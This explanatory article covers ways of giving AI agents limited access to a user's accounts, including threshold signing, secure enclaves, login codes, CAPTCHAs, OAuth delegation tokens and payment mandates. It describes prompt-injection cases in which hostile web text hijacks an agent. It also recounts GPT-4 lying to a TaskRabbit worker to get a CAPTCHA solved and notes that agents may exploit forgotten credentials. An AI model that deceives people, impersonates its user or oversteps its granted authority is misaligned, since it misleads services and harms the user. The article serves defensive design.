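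| Second and third | 22 − 17 = 5 | 17 − 2 × 5 = 7 |

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Someone who has only the 12 can draw a line from it to every possible secret. If the secret were 3, the slope would be 9, and if it were 20, the slope would be 15, because 20 + 15 = 35, which is 12 modulo 23. Since the software picked the slope at random, all 23 secrets remain equally likely. Without the wraparound, a share of 12 and a positive slope would show that the secret was below 12. For real keys, the software uses a prime with more than 70 digits instead of 23, so that nobody can try every possible secret.

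When Ines wants to use the key, the agent's server could collect a second share and calculate the 7, but the server would then have the whole key from that point on. A hijacked agent on that server could copy the key during the first login, and splitting it would no longer protect it.

Threshold signing avoids this because the holders produce a signature together without rebuilding the key. Imagine a toy system in which the signature is the key multiplied by the website's challenge. For a challenge of 3, the correct signature is 7 × 3 = 21. The first two shares are related to the key by 7 = 2 × 12 − 17, so each holder can calculate its own part:

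- The phone computes 2 × 12 × 3 = 72, which is 3 modulo 23.
- The server computes −17 × 3 = −51, which is 18 modulo 23.

The parts add up to 3 + 18 = 21, the correct signature, and no machine has calculated the 7. (In this toy version, anyone who sees a part can work backwards to the share. Real schemes prevent that by mixing fresh random numbers into each signature.)

An attacker who takes over the server now gets only one share, which is useless on its own, and needs the phone's help for every signature. Ines can also change the shares without changing the key. If the holders add a random line that passes through 0, such as 3x, the new line is 7 + 8x and the new shares are 15, 0 and 8. A stolen 17 no longer works with any of them. She could shut an agent out this way without changing the public key on the website, as long as the other holders delete their old shares.

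However, the second holder has to check what it signs. If the phone signs whatever the server sends, a hijacked agent can get a signature just by asking. Threshold signing also works only for credentials that produce signatures, such as passkeys and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, where companies already use it. An ordinary website requires the whole password in its form, so some machine has to put it together. After either kind of login, the agent has the same open session as before.

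### Secure hardware that stays in the middle

*DelegaTEE* (Matetic, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to restrict the session itself, even at a website that accepts only passwords. The researchers designed the system before today's agents existed, to let people lend each other access to their accounts, but an agent could take the borrower's place. It relies on a trusted execution environment, built with Intel's SGX technology, which is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the computer's owner.

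If Ines lends her mailbox to an agent this way, her device first checks which program is running in the protected area, using a statement signed with a key that traces back to Intel. This check is called attestation. If the program is the expected one, her device sends it the password and her rules over an encrypted connection. The program logs in to the mailbox and keeps the password and session cookie. The agent sends its requests to the program, which passes on only those that the rules allow.

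Unlike a vault, the program stays between the agent and the account after the login. A rule could let the agent read messages from hotels and airlines and nothing else, so the search for "passport" would find little. Matetic and colleagues built versions for email, PayPal, card payments, online banking and general websites, all without help from the services. A service's own limited permissions are simpler and usually better, but many services don't offer them.

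The protection depends on the processor's secrets staying secure and Intel's attestation being trustworthy. In the same year, the Foreshadow attack extracted SGX's secret attestation keys, which would let an attacker pass off a fake protected area as genuine. Intel issued fixes, but in 2025 the WireTap attack extracted such a key again through a device attached to a server's memory. That attack needs physical access to the server, which the company running it has. Meta's payout guidelines offer up to $300,000 for certain software attacks on its trusted execution environments but exclude attacks on the hardware and firmware.

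The program in the protected area also has to interpret each website well enough to apply the rules. Blocking a payment over €300 is easy if the amount is in a known field, but after a redesign the program may read the wrong field. Somebody has to write and maintain these rules for every service, which is probably the largest burden. The service also still sees an ordinary login by Ines. If it forbids account sharing, it may close her account, however carefully the hardware restricted the agent.

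## Letting an agent answer codes, security questions and tests for humans

A service can rarely tell who is using an account. When it needs to check, it sends a verification challenge, which the right person should be able to answer and others should not. This may be a one-time code, a question about a first pet or a puzzle that involves picking out traffic lights in photos. An agent that answers the challenge saves its user perhaps half a minute, but the service may then wrongly treat the user as present.

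### What a correct answer proves

A service can't tell from a six-digit code who typed it. Emailed login links are similar. Stytch, a company that sells login software, says users prove who they are by receiving the link and clicking it before it expires. The service observes only the click and infers that the user made it, because hardly anyone else could have opened the email in time.

The strength of that inference depends on how much more often the correct answer arrives when the user is present than when she is absent. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

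P(correct answer | user present) / P(correct answer | user absent)

The vertical bar means "given that". Multiplying the odds before the challenge by this ratio gives the odds after a correct answer. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a correct answer provides no evidence.

Suppose the airline receives Ines's password from an unfamiliar computer and thinks there is a 50% chance that she is there. It emails her a code. Ines would enter the code correctly 95% of the time. A stranger who has only her password would do so 1% of the time, mostly by tricking her into passing the code on. A correct code is therefore 95 times as likely to come from Ines as from a stranger, so the airline can be 99% sure that she is there.

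Now suppose that Ines's agent has her password, reads her mail and enters 99% of codes correctly. Some of the logins in her absence come from strangers and some from the agent. If the agent's share is s, then

P(correct answer | user absent) = s × 99% + (1 − s) × 1%

and the code loses its value quickly as s grows. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

| Agent's share of logins in Ines's absence | P(correct answer given that she is absent) | Likelihood ratio | Airline's confidence that she is there |
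|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 95 | 99% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 8.8 | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 99% | 0.96 | 49% |

In the last row, a correct code is very slight evidence that someone other than Ines entered it, because the agent makes fewer typing errors than she does. An agent that can always answer is a perfect impersonator in the sense that the service cannot use the answer to tell the agent from Ines.

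The airline may not mind if the agent types the code, as long as it books the flight that Ines wanted. The code still keeps out strangers who can't read her mail. It no longer protects the airline against the agent itself, for example when the agent obeys an injected instruction, but that may be tolerable for a flight booking. A bank that sends a code before a €5,000 transfer, however, usually does so to make a person look at the amount.

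Ines can restore much of the evidence by approving each code on her own phone. If she mistakenly approved 5% of the requests she didn't expect, the ratio for whether she wanted the login would be about 95 ÷ 5 = 19, which is worse than 95 but much better than 1.

### How two factors become one

Services ask for two factors because a thief who gets one usually doesn't get the other. Suppose a thief steals Ines's airline password with a probability of 2% a year, and breaks into the mailbox that receives her codes with a probability of 1%, independently of the password. Both then fall with a probability of

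2% × 1% = 0.02% a year

or 1 in 5,000. If one agent has both the password and the mailbox, and somebody takes it over with a probability of 1% a year, the chance that both fall is at least 1%, which is 50 times higher. The agent needn't be less secure than the mailbox for this to happen. Two unlikely events had to coincide before, and now one is enough.

Giving the agent only one of the factors is much safer:

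| What the agent has | How both factors can fall | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | Theft of each | 0.02% |
| The password only | Theft of the password or takeover of the agent, plus theft of the mailbox | 0.03% |
| The mailbox only | Theft of the mailbox or takeover of the agent, plus theft of the password | 0.04% |
| Both | Takeover of the agent, or theft of each | 1.02% |

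These figures are illustrative too, and the factor of 50 depends on the thefts being independent. Malware on Ines's laptop could capture her password and open her mailbox at the same time. If the chance of that were 0.2% a year, the risk without an agent would already be 0.22%, and the agent would multiply it by five or six instead of 50. At a service that lets anyone with the mailbox reset the password, emailed codes added little as a second factor to begin with, so the agent can't take much protection away.

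Many people who keep their passwords and the seeds for their authenticator codes in the same password manager accept having both factors in one place for convenience. Giving both to an agent adds a risk that a password manager doesn't have, because an agent may read email from strangers and act on it, and many takeovers of an agent would begin that way.

If Ines wants the agent to use a code from her authenticator app, she should read out that one code and keep the seed to herself.

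### What Dots, Muse and Grok Bot do with codes

OpenAI has changed its approach within a few months. In August 2026, when the browser in ChatGPT Work began completing tasks on signed-in websites, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* said users might also need to enter a security code themselves. 字母榜's *验证码拦不住个人Agent了* (2026), a Chinese report on agents and login codes, describes a user who asked a dot to handle travel arrangements in late September. The dot had access to the user's mailbox but did not use the code sent there, so the user had to step in.

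On November 8, James Sun of OpenAI's product team announced that dots could now use login codes that arrive in a connected mailbox. The user can allow this once or always. Some users immediately asked whether "always" could apply to a single website and account instead of every login. Their request makes sense, because someone who is tired of entering codes for a streaming service may not want the agent to enter codes for a bank.

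Because dots can now use saved passwords, a dot with a standing permission for codes can supply both the password and the code for some accounts. The main human step left is approving the saved login, and one approval lasts until the website's session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says the user must take over for the most sensitive actions, "like changing a password or transferring money". It also advises people never to paste security codes into the chat, where its password protections do not apply.

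OpenAI handles payments more strictly. *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13 for some American subscribers. Before a dot pays with it, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then approves the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID or Touch ID. An agent that can read every message in the mailbox still can't supply Ines's face or fingerprint. Ines also sees the details of the purchase she is approving, whereas she can't see from a login code alone what the agent will do afterwards.

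OpenAI also trusts emailed codes less for its own high-risk accounts. Its optional Advanced Account Security turns off email and text sign-in codes and requires passkeys or physical security keys. It also disables account recovery by email or text because, OpenAI explains, an attacker who has compromised the mailbox or phone number could use it to get into the account. When OpenAI wants extra verification of a login, it sends a request to the ChatGPT app, but it also allows an emailed code if the request can't be delivered. If Ines hasn't turned on Advanced Account Security and connects the mailbox that receives these codes to her dot, a hijacked dot might be able to read a code that protects the account she uses to control it.

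Meta was more cautious with Muse at first. 字母榜 reports that, at launch, Meta said Muse's email connector filtered out one-time codes, password-reset links and login links so that the agent could not use them to enter the user's other accounts. If it worked perfectly, such a filter would make Ines much safer, removing the 6 points in her account access graph for accounts that her mailbox can reset.

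Such a filter has to recognize every relevant message, in every language and layout, because missing one unusual reset email is enough to let someone into an account. Muse may also reach the messages by routes the filter doesn't cover. Sheasha writes that Muse can build its own connectors to services that offer an API, and those connectors would not necessarily include Meta's filter. A filter in the connector also might not help if Ines logged Muse in to her mailbox's website through the browser. Even with a filter, users can let 1Password fill in codes for Muse, and the website then receives a correct code that the user didn't type.

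Grok Bot can read login codes in the user's connected Gmail or Outlook mailbox, which makes it more convenient than Muse was at launch and easier to misuse. Mailbox providers could reduce these differences between agents by filtering codes for all of them. Google may find that unpopular. After it announced new controls in November on how AI assistants access Gmail, business customers and developers complained that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

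Agents often can't read codes sent by text message. 字母榜 notes that users may still have to take over when a dot is asked for one. Some users have been able to text their dot since October, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that this doesn't give the dot access to their other text conversations. An intruder may be able to divert Ines's texts to a new SIM card, but a code texted to her alone protects her better against her own agent than one sent to an email account they can both read. An authenticator app on her phone is better still. Neither helps if she runs the agent on a laptop that displays her texts or stores the app's seed.

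### A mailbox for the agent

An agent that has its own email address can receive codes without impersonating anyone. *Grok Bot just got its own email address* (Hall, 2026) reported this option in October. According to IT之家's *马斯克旗下Grok Bot新增专属邮箱，AI助手开始拥有独立“联络点* (2026), users can claim an address ending in "@mail.grokbot.com", which the bot can use to sign up for services, contact businesses and arrange appointments. Muse users can set up a dedicated address too, and *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) recommends it as a way to share particular messages without handing over the whole inbox.

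If a service sends a code to the bot's own email address, a correct answer truthfully shows that the bot can read its own mail. A hijacked bot can reach the accounts that use this address, but not the ones that use Ines's. She can forward a hotel confirmation to the bot without giving it access to 15 years of other documents.

Giving the agent a separate mailbox doesn't work everywhere yet. 字母榜 describes a user who asked Grok Bot to sign up for three AI services with the bot's own address. It succeeded at Perplexity. Claude's email contained only a login button, and the bot couldn't get the link behind it. The bot also opened a ChatGPT account, but the account was suspended within half an hour for unknown reasons. A separate mailbox also doesn't help with Ines's existing accounts unless she moves them to the new address, and then she depends on the agent's maker to keep that address working.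 It is best for new accounts that she could manage without.

### Security questions

Security questions were often weak evidence of identity before agents existed. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015), a study of Google's security questions, Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues estimated that an attacker with one guess would find an English-speaking user's favorite food 19.7% of the time. If Ines remembered her own answer 80% of the time, she would be only about four times as likely as the attacker to answer correctly. The researchers also found that 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their answers when they needed them.

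An agent weakens security questions further because it may have access to the answers without being given them. Ines's mail and photos probably contain her dog's name, her old street and her mother's maiden name. Keeping the official answers out of the agent's notes doesn't help if it can find the same facts elsewhere.

She can treat the question as a second password instead. If the bank asks for her first pet, she can enter a string of random letters and keep it in her vault. Neither the agent nor a cousin could work that out from old photos. But if the agent can request the answer from the vault along with the password, she has given both to the same program again. Security questions also appear mostly in account recovery, when the usual proofs of identity have failed, so an agent that can answer them may be able to replace the password and lock her out.

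### When the agent calls the bank

Grok Bot can now phone a person or business, make a request, note the reply and send the user a summary, according to Elon Musk's description, cited by 字母榜. This is useful for asking whether a restaurant has a table for four. But a bank employee will want to know who is calling, and may ask for a date of birth, part of a card number and a recent payment, all of which an agent with access to Ines's mail could provide.

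The agent can honestly say that it is an AI agent calling for Ines. The bank may refuse to continue, as it might with a neighbor calling for her, but it can decide knowing the facts. If the agent says that it is Ines, perhaps in a copy of her voice, the employee will probably take everything that follows as her own words. The Toronto keyboard sale showed how easily this happens in writing. On a call it is worse for Ines, because the bank may keep a recording in which "Ines" agrees to something, while she has only the agent's summary.

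Relay services for deaf people offer a better model. An operator reads out what the customer types and types back what the employee says. The operator makes the call possible but doesn't have to know the customer's secrets in advance or pretend to be the customer. An agent could likewise get through the menu, wait on hold and then pass the bank's questions to Ines. If a 30-minute call includes 25 minutes of waiting, the agent saves her most of the time even if she joins for the identity check. She should prefer relaying a one-time code to relaying her mother's maiden name, because the code is useless afterwards, whereas the agent could reuse the name on the next call.

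Incoming calls need more caution. Criminals often pose as a bank's fraud department and ask for the code that has "just arrived", which they need to complete their own login. An agent that answered the phone and could read codes would be an ideal target, because it can respond within seconds and the caller can try the same story on thousands of agents. A bank that calls Ines has no good reason to ask for a login code, so her agent should never read one out to a caller.

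### Family code words

A relative's voice was good evidence of who was calling when few people could imitate it, but software can now clone a voice from a short recording. In December 2024, the FBI warned the public about criminals' use of generative AI and advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify one another's identity. If a caller who sounds like Ines says she has had an accident and needs money, her mother can ask for the word.

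The word works because it exists only in a few people's heads. If Ines remembers it 90% of the time and a stranger guesses it once in 1,000 tries, a correct answer is 900 times as likely from Ines as from a stranger. That makes up for her voice now being weak evidence of who is calling. If her agent knows the word and somebody hijacks the agent, a correct answer is only about 0.9 times as likely from Ines as from the hijacker. The agent may also have recordings of her voice, her calendar and her recent messages, so it could supply everything else her mother might listen for.

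Ines's mother might then be worse off than if the family had never chosen a word, because she has learned to stop doubting a caller who says it. Otherwise, she might hang up and call Ines back.

A family can leak the word to an agent without meaning to. Ines might put it in a note, send it to her brother in a chat that her agent reads, or say it on a call that an assistant transcribes. Her mother's agent could also pick it up while screening her calls. The family should agree on the word in person and replace it if anyone uses it where an agent could read or hear it.

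Ines can let her agent contact her mother without giving it a secret. The agent can identify itself, and Ines and her mother can agree on what its messages may ask for. Her mother might accept "Ines's assistant says the train is an hour late" but ignore any request for money.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as marking every picture that contains a bus. It tests only whether some human is there, while a code tests whether Ines is. Websites use these puzzles to stop programs from opening thousands of accounts, buying up concert tickets or copying whole sites.

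Programs have become good at passing tests meant to tell humans from computers. In a safety test before its 2023 release, GPT-4 still needed help with a CAPTCHA, and got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve it by claiming to have a vision impairment. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reported software that solved 100% of the image puzzles in a widely used Google system. It also found that the system relied heavily on cookies and browsing history, as well as the puzzles, to judge whether a user was human.

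Consumer agents have started to solve human-verification puzzles as well. 字母榜 reports that in early November 2026 a Reddit user described how the Sol model in Codex offered to complete a website's puzzle and did so once the user agreed. That is a single anecdote, and complex image puzzles may still make an agent hand over to its user. But solving a puzzle is becoming much weaker evidence that a visitor is human. If people solve a puzzle 85% of the time and programs 98%, the likelihood ratio is 0.87, meaning that a person is less likely than a program to solve it. A website that judged visitors by the answer alone would then do slightly better to admit those who failed.

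There is a decent case for letting the agent solve the puzzle. Ines wants one ticket and could have solved the puzzle herself, and the website loses nothing if the agent does it instead. A picture puzzle may also keep a blind person from using a service meant to be open to everyone, and an agent can remove that barrier.

The case against letting agents pass tests for humans is mostly about the harm to other people. The website can't distinguish an agent that buys one ticket from 10,000 agents that buy every seat in the stadium, and the puzzle was a crude way of limiting both. If agents routinely tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", websites will replace it with something more intrusive, such as a phone number, an identity document or a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a real person. People without agents will have to pass these checks too. A simpler objection is that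 the agent's answer is false, and Ines may lose her account if the website notices.

Solving the puzzle by hand for an agent still isn't entirely honest, because the website treats the rest of the visit as human although the agent takes over again a second later. It differs from letting the agent solve the puzzle because Ines has at least seen where her agent is going, and a person can't do this for 10,000 tickets.

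### A rule for each challenge

The rules below are for someone like Ines, who uses an agent for ordinary errands and also has accounts whose loss would seriously harm her.

| Challenge | Rule | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed login code | Allow it once, for a login you have just asked for. Choose "always" only if it can't affect important accounts. | The agent can't finish a task overnight. |
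| Texted or app code | Keep the messages and the seed where the agent can't read them, and enter the code yourself. | You have to be within reach of your phone. |
| Reset or login link | Don't let the agent open a reset link. Let it open a login link only if you asked for that login. | Some services offer no other way in. |
| Security question | Use a random answer from a vault, and handle account recovery yourself. | If you lose the vault, you may lose the account. |
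| Identity check by phone | Have the agent say what it is, and give the answers yourself. | The bank may hang up, and some people can't manage calls. |
| Family code word | Don't tell any agent, including your relatives' agents. | In an emergency, the agent may be the only one able to call. |
| CAPTCHA | Have the agent stop and ask, unless the website accepts agents. | The puzzle no longer keeps programs out anyway. |

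The objection about emergencies is the least troubling of these. If Ines is unconscious, her agent can call her mother, identify itself and name the hospital. Her mother doesn't need the code word, because she can look up the hospital's number and call it, and the hospital's confirmation is better evidence than the code word.

The objection to the phone rule is harder to answer when someone can't handle calls even with an agent relaying the questions. An agent that gives the answers may be that person's only way to reach the bank without depending on a relative. The agent should still identify itself as an agent, but the customer, like the housebound man whose bank has no proxy accounts, may reasonably share more with an agent than Ines should.

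Inconvenience is the most serious objection to the rules on codes, because people who tire of entering codes can switch them off. With the illustrative numbers from above, the yearly risk to Ines's airline account is 1.02% if an agent has both her password and her codes. If she turned the codes off and the agent kept the password, a thief would need only the password, and the risk would be 2.98%. Letting the agent answer the codes is much riskier than answering them herself, but it carries about a third of the risk of having no codes.

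## Giving the agent limited authority of its own

One-time codes and identity checks are awkward for an agent that logs in as Ines. An agent with its own token doesn't have to pass them, because Ines passes them herself when she grants it permission. From then on, the airline can tell her agent's requests from hers. Suppose that on Monday she asks the agent to buy one flight to Chicago for up to $600 before Friday.

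### From consent to expiry

For such cases, South recommends a form of delegation called an on-behalf-of flow. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets apps read online calendars. For Ines, it could run as follows:

1. The agent generates a long random string and keeps it. It sends Ines to the airline's login page with its request and a hash of the string.
2. Ines logs in on her phone with her passkey. The airline's page names the agent, the price limit and the deadline, and she approves.
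3. The airline sends a short-lived code to the agent through Ines's browser.
4. The agent sends the code and the random string straight to the airline, which checks the string against the hash. Someone who intercepted only the code would fail here. The airline then issues an access token that works for ten minutes, and a refresh token that the agent can exchange for new access tokens until the end of Thursday.
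5. The agent attaches its current access token to each search and to the purchase. The booking server compares each request with the limits in the token before it acts.
6. After Thursday the airline issues no more tokens, so the agent's access ends without Ines having to do anything.

A thief can use a copied access token for at most ten minutes, but a refresh token works for days, so the agent's maker should guard it like a password. Ines also has to approve the request on a device the agent can't operate, because otherwise the agent could grant itself the permission.

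### The token, field by field

An access token can be a short text that the airline's login server signs. Ines's might look like this, with the times in readable form:

```
{
  "iss": "airline-login",
  "sub": "customer-4471",
  "act": { "sub": "ines-travel-agent" },
  "aud": "airline-booking",
  "scope": "flights.search flights.buy",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_purchase",
    "max_purchases": 1,
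    "max_price": "600 USD",
    "buy_before": "Friday 00:00"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the agent's public key" },
  "iat": "Monday 10:00",
  "exp": "Monday 10:10"
}
```

| Field | What the booking server learns from it |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | Which server issued the token, and so whose signature to check |
| sub (subject) | The customer whose authority the agent is using, here Ines |
| act (actor) | The agent that is making the request |
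| aud (audience) | The only server that should accept the token |
| scope | The broad kinds of action that Ines allowed |
| authorization_details | The exact limits on the purchase |
| cnf (confirmation) | Which key the sender must prove it has |
| iat, exp | When the token was new and when it stops working |

The agent can read all this but can't change 600 to 6,000, because the signature would no longer match. The "act" field distinguishes delegation from impersonation in the airline's log. A token without it can leave Ines with the same problem as a shared password.

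A signature alone can't enforce the limit of one purchase, because the token doesn't change when the agent buys a ticket. The booking server has to count purchases across all the access tokens issued under Ines's approval. Otherwise, the agent could buy another ticket with a new token every ten minutes.

### What each limit blocks

Each part of the token prevents a different misuse:

| Misuse | What blocks it |
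|---|---|
| The agent changes the email address on Ines's account | Scope |
| The agent buys a $900 ticket, or two tickets | Authorization details |
| An intruder at the airline's hotel partner tries to buy flights with a token meant for the hotel | Audience |
| A thief uses a token found in a log | Proof of possession |
| The agent buys a ticket on Saturday | Expiry |
| A web page tricks the agent into buying a $590 ticket for a stranger | None of these |

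A scope alone is too coarse for a purchase, since "flights.buy" would also let the agent buy a first-class ticket to Sydney. According to NIST, concern about such coarse, fixed scopes led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets an agent specify details such as an amount and a deadline when it requests permission.

Proof of possession addresses the weakness of bearer tokens. *Agentic IAM · Who's Calling?*, dasith.me's slides on identity for agents, traces that weakness to a design choice in OAuth 2.0. The original version of OAuth required a signature on every request, which developers found fiddly. OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on the encrypted connection instead.

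An extension called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) brings the signature back. The agent generates a key pair, and the airline puts a hash of the public key in the token's "cnf" field. With every request, the agent signs a short statement containing the address it is contacting, the time, a hash of the token and a number it has not used before. The server checks the signature against the public key, and checks that key against the hash in the token. A thief with only the token can't produce the statement. A thief who copies an old statement can't use it at another address, and can't reuse it at the same one if the server keeps a record of the number.

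Chen and colleagues found agent skills that leaked tokens into the model's context. DPoP would make many of these leaks harmless, as long as the private key didn't leak too. It doesn't help when an attacker controls the agent. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) notes that malicious code inside a legitimate agent can still use the agent's key.

### The confused deputy

None of the limits blocks one kind of misuse, which is older than AI agents. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on a computer that many customers shared. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The customer had no permission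 to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and used the authority of one to carry out the request of the other.

Ines's agent can become a confused deputy, meaning that someone without authority tricks it into misusing its own. For example, a travel page could contain a hidden instruction to book the ticket in a stranger's name. If the agent obeys, the airline has no reason to refuse, because the token is genuine, the key is correct, and a $590 purchase on Wednesday is within the token's limits.

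Hardy's remedy was to require anyone who names a file to also hand over the right to use it. The customer had no right to the billing file, so he could not have given the compiler that right. This remedy works less well for an agent. Web pages have no authority to hand over, but the agent must still let them influence how it uses Ines's authority, because they list the fares.

Leaving the agent less to decide does help. If the permission also fixed the passenger and the destination, an agent hijacked by hostile text could at worst book Ines an inconvenient or overpriced flight to Chicago. Even without those limits, she can lose at most $600 through this token, whereas a hijacked agent with her password could cancel her other trips and use a saved card. But each extra limit also rules out something she might have liked, such as flying to Milwaukee for $200 and taking a train from there.

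A narrow token also doesn't stop an agent from looking for other ways in. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials.

### Turning a sentence into rules

Few people would write such limits as a list of fields, so South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's sentence into formal rules. In their example, a user allows an agent to read and write the folders of one project but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a policy that lists the permitted folders and denies access to a folder called "financials2023". The user reviews the policy and corrects it if necessary. Ordinary software then enforces it, so hostile text that fools the agent doesn't change what the agent can open.

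They recommend writing the rules mainly about resources, such as files, accounts and APIs, because software can list these and check each request against the list, whereas a task such as "sort out my trip" has no clear boundary. A plain-language instruction can still guide the agent within the rules, but they don't consider it reliable enough to enforce anything by itself.

The translation can go wrong even with Ines's simple request. "Before Friday" could mean that the agent must buy the ticket by then or that she must fly by then, and the $600 may or may not include a suitcase. The model will probably pick one reading and write a rule from it, and Ines has to notice if that reading is wrong. South and colleagues concede that users may miss subtle errors, and that an injected instruction could make the model write a wider policy than the user intended. The model that writes the rules should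 therefore be given Ines's instruction but none of the web pages or mail that the agent reads.

Their framework then attaches the rules to three signed tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ines. An OpenID provider, a company such as Google that vouches for people's logins, issues it as it would for an ordinary login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe what it is and isn't able to do.
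- The delegation token contains the limits and the expiry date. Ines signs it, and it includes references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

The hashes tie the three together, so another agent can't present Ines's delegation as its own. In the telemedicine example from the same proposal, the portal could have read in the agent-ID token that the agent couldn't watch the specialist's video. The framework could also work at many services, whereas the airline's token works only at the airline. If a service requires proof that Ines is a real person, that proof can be sent with the delegation.

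Its main drawback is weaker privacy. The OpenID provider takes part in every login, so it can see which services Ines's agent visits and build a profile of her. She may also have to approve the agent separately at each service, as people do when they set up a new email program. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that Ines or her agent could show directly to the airline, revealing only what the airline needs to know.

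### Delegation without a central provider

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI*, work out a version of this in which no company vouches for anybody. People and agents have decentralized identifiers, which they derive from their own public keys. The user signs a delegation credential that names the agent, one permission, a start time and an end time. A program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, allows an action only if four conditions hold together:

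authorized = agent belongs to user AND user delegated this permission AND time is within the window AND user has not revoked it

In the paper's invented example, Alice lets a trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Midway through, the bot starts responding more slowly than it has in the past, which suggests that someone may have swapped its model, and Alice revokes the permission while a $50,000 trade is pending. To stop the trade, the revocation must become final before the trade's waiting period ends. Trades over $10,000 wait for 64 blocks, about 13 minutes at 12 seconds a block, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice has the remaining 44 blocks, or roughly nine minutes, to revoke the permission after the bot submits the trade. Ines's $600 ticket would be below the $10,000 threshold and would have no waiting period.

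The proposal includes proofs but no report of a working system. The proofs apply only to actions that the program on the ledger controls, so an airline that sells tickets from its own database would have to check the credential itself. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that the credential can show who is liable for the agent's actions but can't make that person pay more than any collateral locked in advance.

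### When agents delegate to other agents

Ines's agent may not do the whole job itself. It might ask a specialized agent to compare fares and another to make the booking. South describes such chains as a main source of the agents' power and also of new risks, because the airline at the end of the chain has to verify every link back to Ines. The remedy is scope attenuation, which means that permissions shrink at each step:

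| Who | May do | Spending limit | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Everything in her account | None | – |
| Her agent | Search, buy one flight | $600 | End of Thursday |
| Fare-comparison agent | Search | $0 | Monday evening |

The white paper describes two ways to enforce this. With token exchange, Ines's agent sends its token to the airline's login server and asks for a narrower one for the helper. The new token can record the chain in nested "act" fields, with the helper in the outer field and Ines's agent in the inner one. The server can refuse a request for wider powers and has a record of what to cancel, but the agents have to contact it at each step, which takes time.

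The other way uses token formats such as macaroons, which any holder can narrow without asking anybody. A macaroon relies on a one-way function H that combines a key and a text into a short tag. The airline has a secret key K and issues Ines's agent a permission with the tag

t₀ = H(K, "search, buy one flight, $600")

To restrict the helper, the agent adds a line of text and computes a new tag from the old one:

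t₁ = H(t₀, "search only")

It passes on both lines and t₁ but keeps t₀. The airline knows K, so it can recompute the tags and check that t₁ is correct. The helper can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove "search only", because that would require t₀, and H can't be run backwards to recover it. A drawback of this independence is that the airline may not know the helper exists until the helper contacts it. South considers revocation along such chains largely unsolved. Limiting the number of times a token works is a partial remedy, because it limits the damage even if a revocation arrives late.

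Shrinking each permission doesn't necessarily keep the total within the limit. If Ines's agent gives two helpers a limit of $600 each, neither has more than the agent had, but together they can spend $1,200. A server has to track their combined spending, just as with the limit of one purchase.

### Payments

The airline's token lets the agent book, but the bank that issued Ines's card also needs evidence that she approved the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this through mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user approved. AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work* describes the current version, in which an open mandate records the user's limits and a closed mandate ties the approval to the final checkout and payment. Ines's open mandate would cover one flight for up to $600 before Friday, and her closed mandate would cover a particular ticket for $540.

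In the original version, which South describes, she could sign for the particular ticket herself or let the agent sign if the purchase met her conditions exactly. The second option lets the agent buy a cheap fare at three in the morning. It also brings back the confused deputy problem, since a ticket for a stranger may meet every condition she thought to write down. The mandates would then give her and her bank a much clearer record in a dispute than a shared password would, but they wouldn't have stopped the purchase.

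A mandate isn't a means of payment. AAIF notes that the agent still needs a credential it can use at checkout without exposing the real card number, and that Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each built a limited one. Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates the agent to the merchant. The merchant then knows it isn't dealing with an anonymous bot, but it may still need evidence of what the customer wanted.

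The Authority Protocol, which Blackburn and colleagues propose, adds stricter checks just before the money moves. They run ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment products, and they designed the protocol mostly with businesses in mind. For Ines's ticket it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes the purchase, and the system computes a hash of all its details, including payer, payee, amount and currency.
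2. The system checks the proposal against Ines's limits and sets aside $540 of her $600, so that no other request can use the same money.
3. It issues a credential that works once, for this hash only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
4. The payment service recomputes the hash from the payment it is about to send. If anything has changed, such as the account receiving the money, the hashes differ and the payment fails.

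Setting the money aside solves the problem of the two helpers. In ChainIT's example, an agent submits two $4,000 payments at the same moment with $5,000 left in its monthly budget. A system that only read the balance might approve both, but setting aside $4,000 for the first leaves too little for the second. The protocol also covers the common case where the connection fails after the agent has pressed "buy". The system must find out whether the payment went through before it tries again, because otherwise it could buy Ines two tickets.

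Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that somebody with proper authority can still approve a fraudulent invoice. They also say that existing payment networks don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so each network would need an adapter. Ines can't use the protocol at her airline unless the airline or its payment company adopts it.

### What works today

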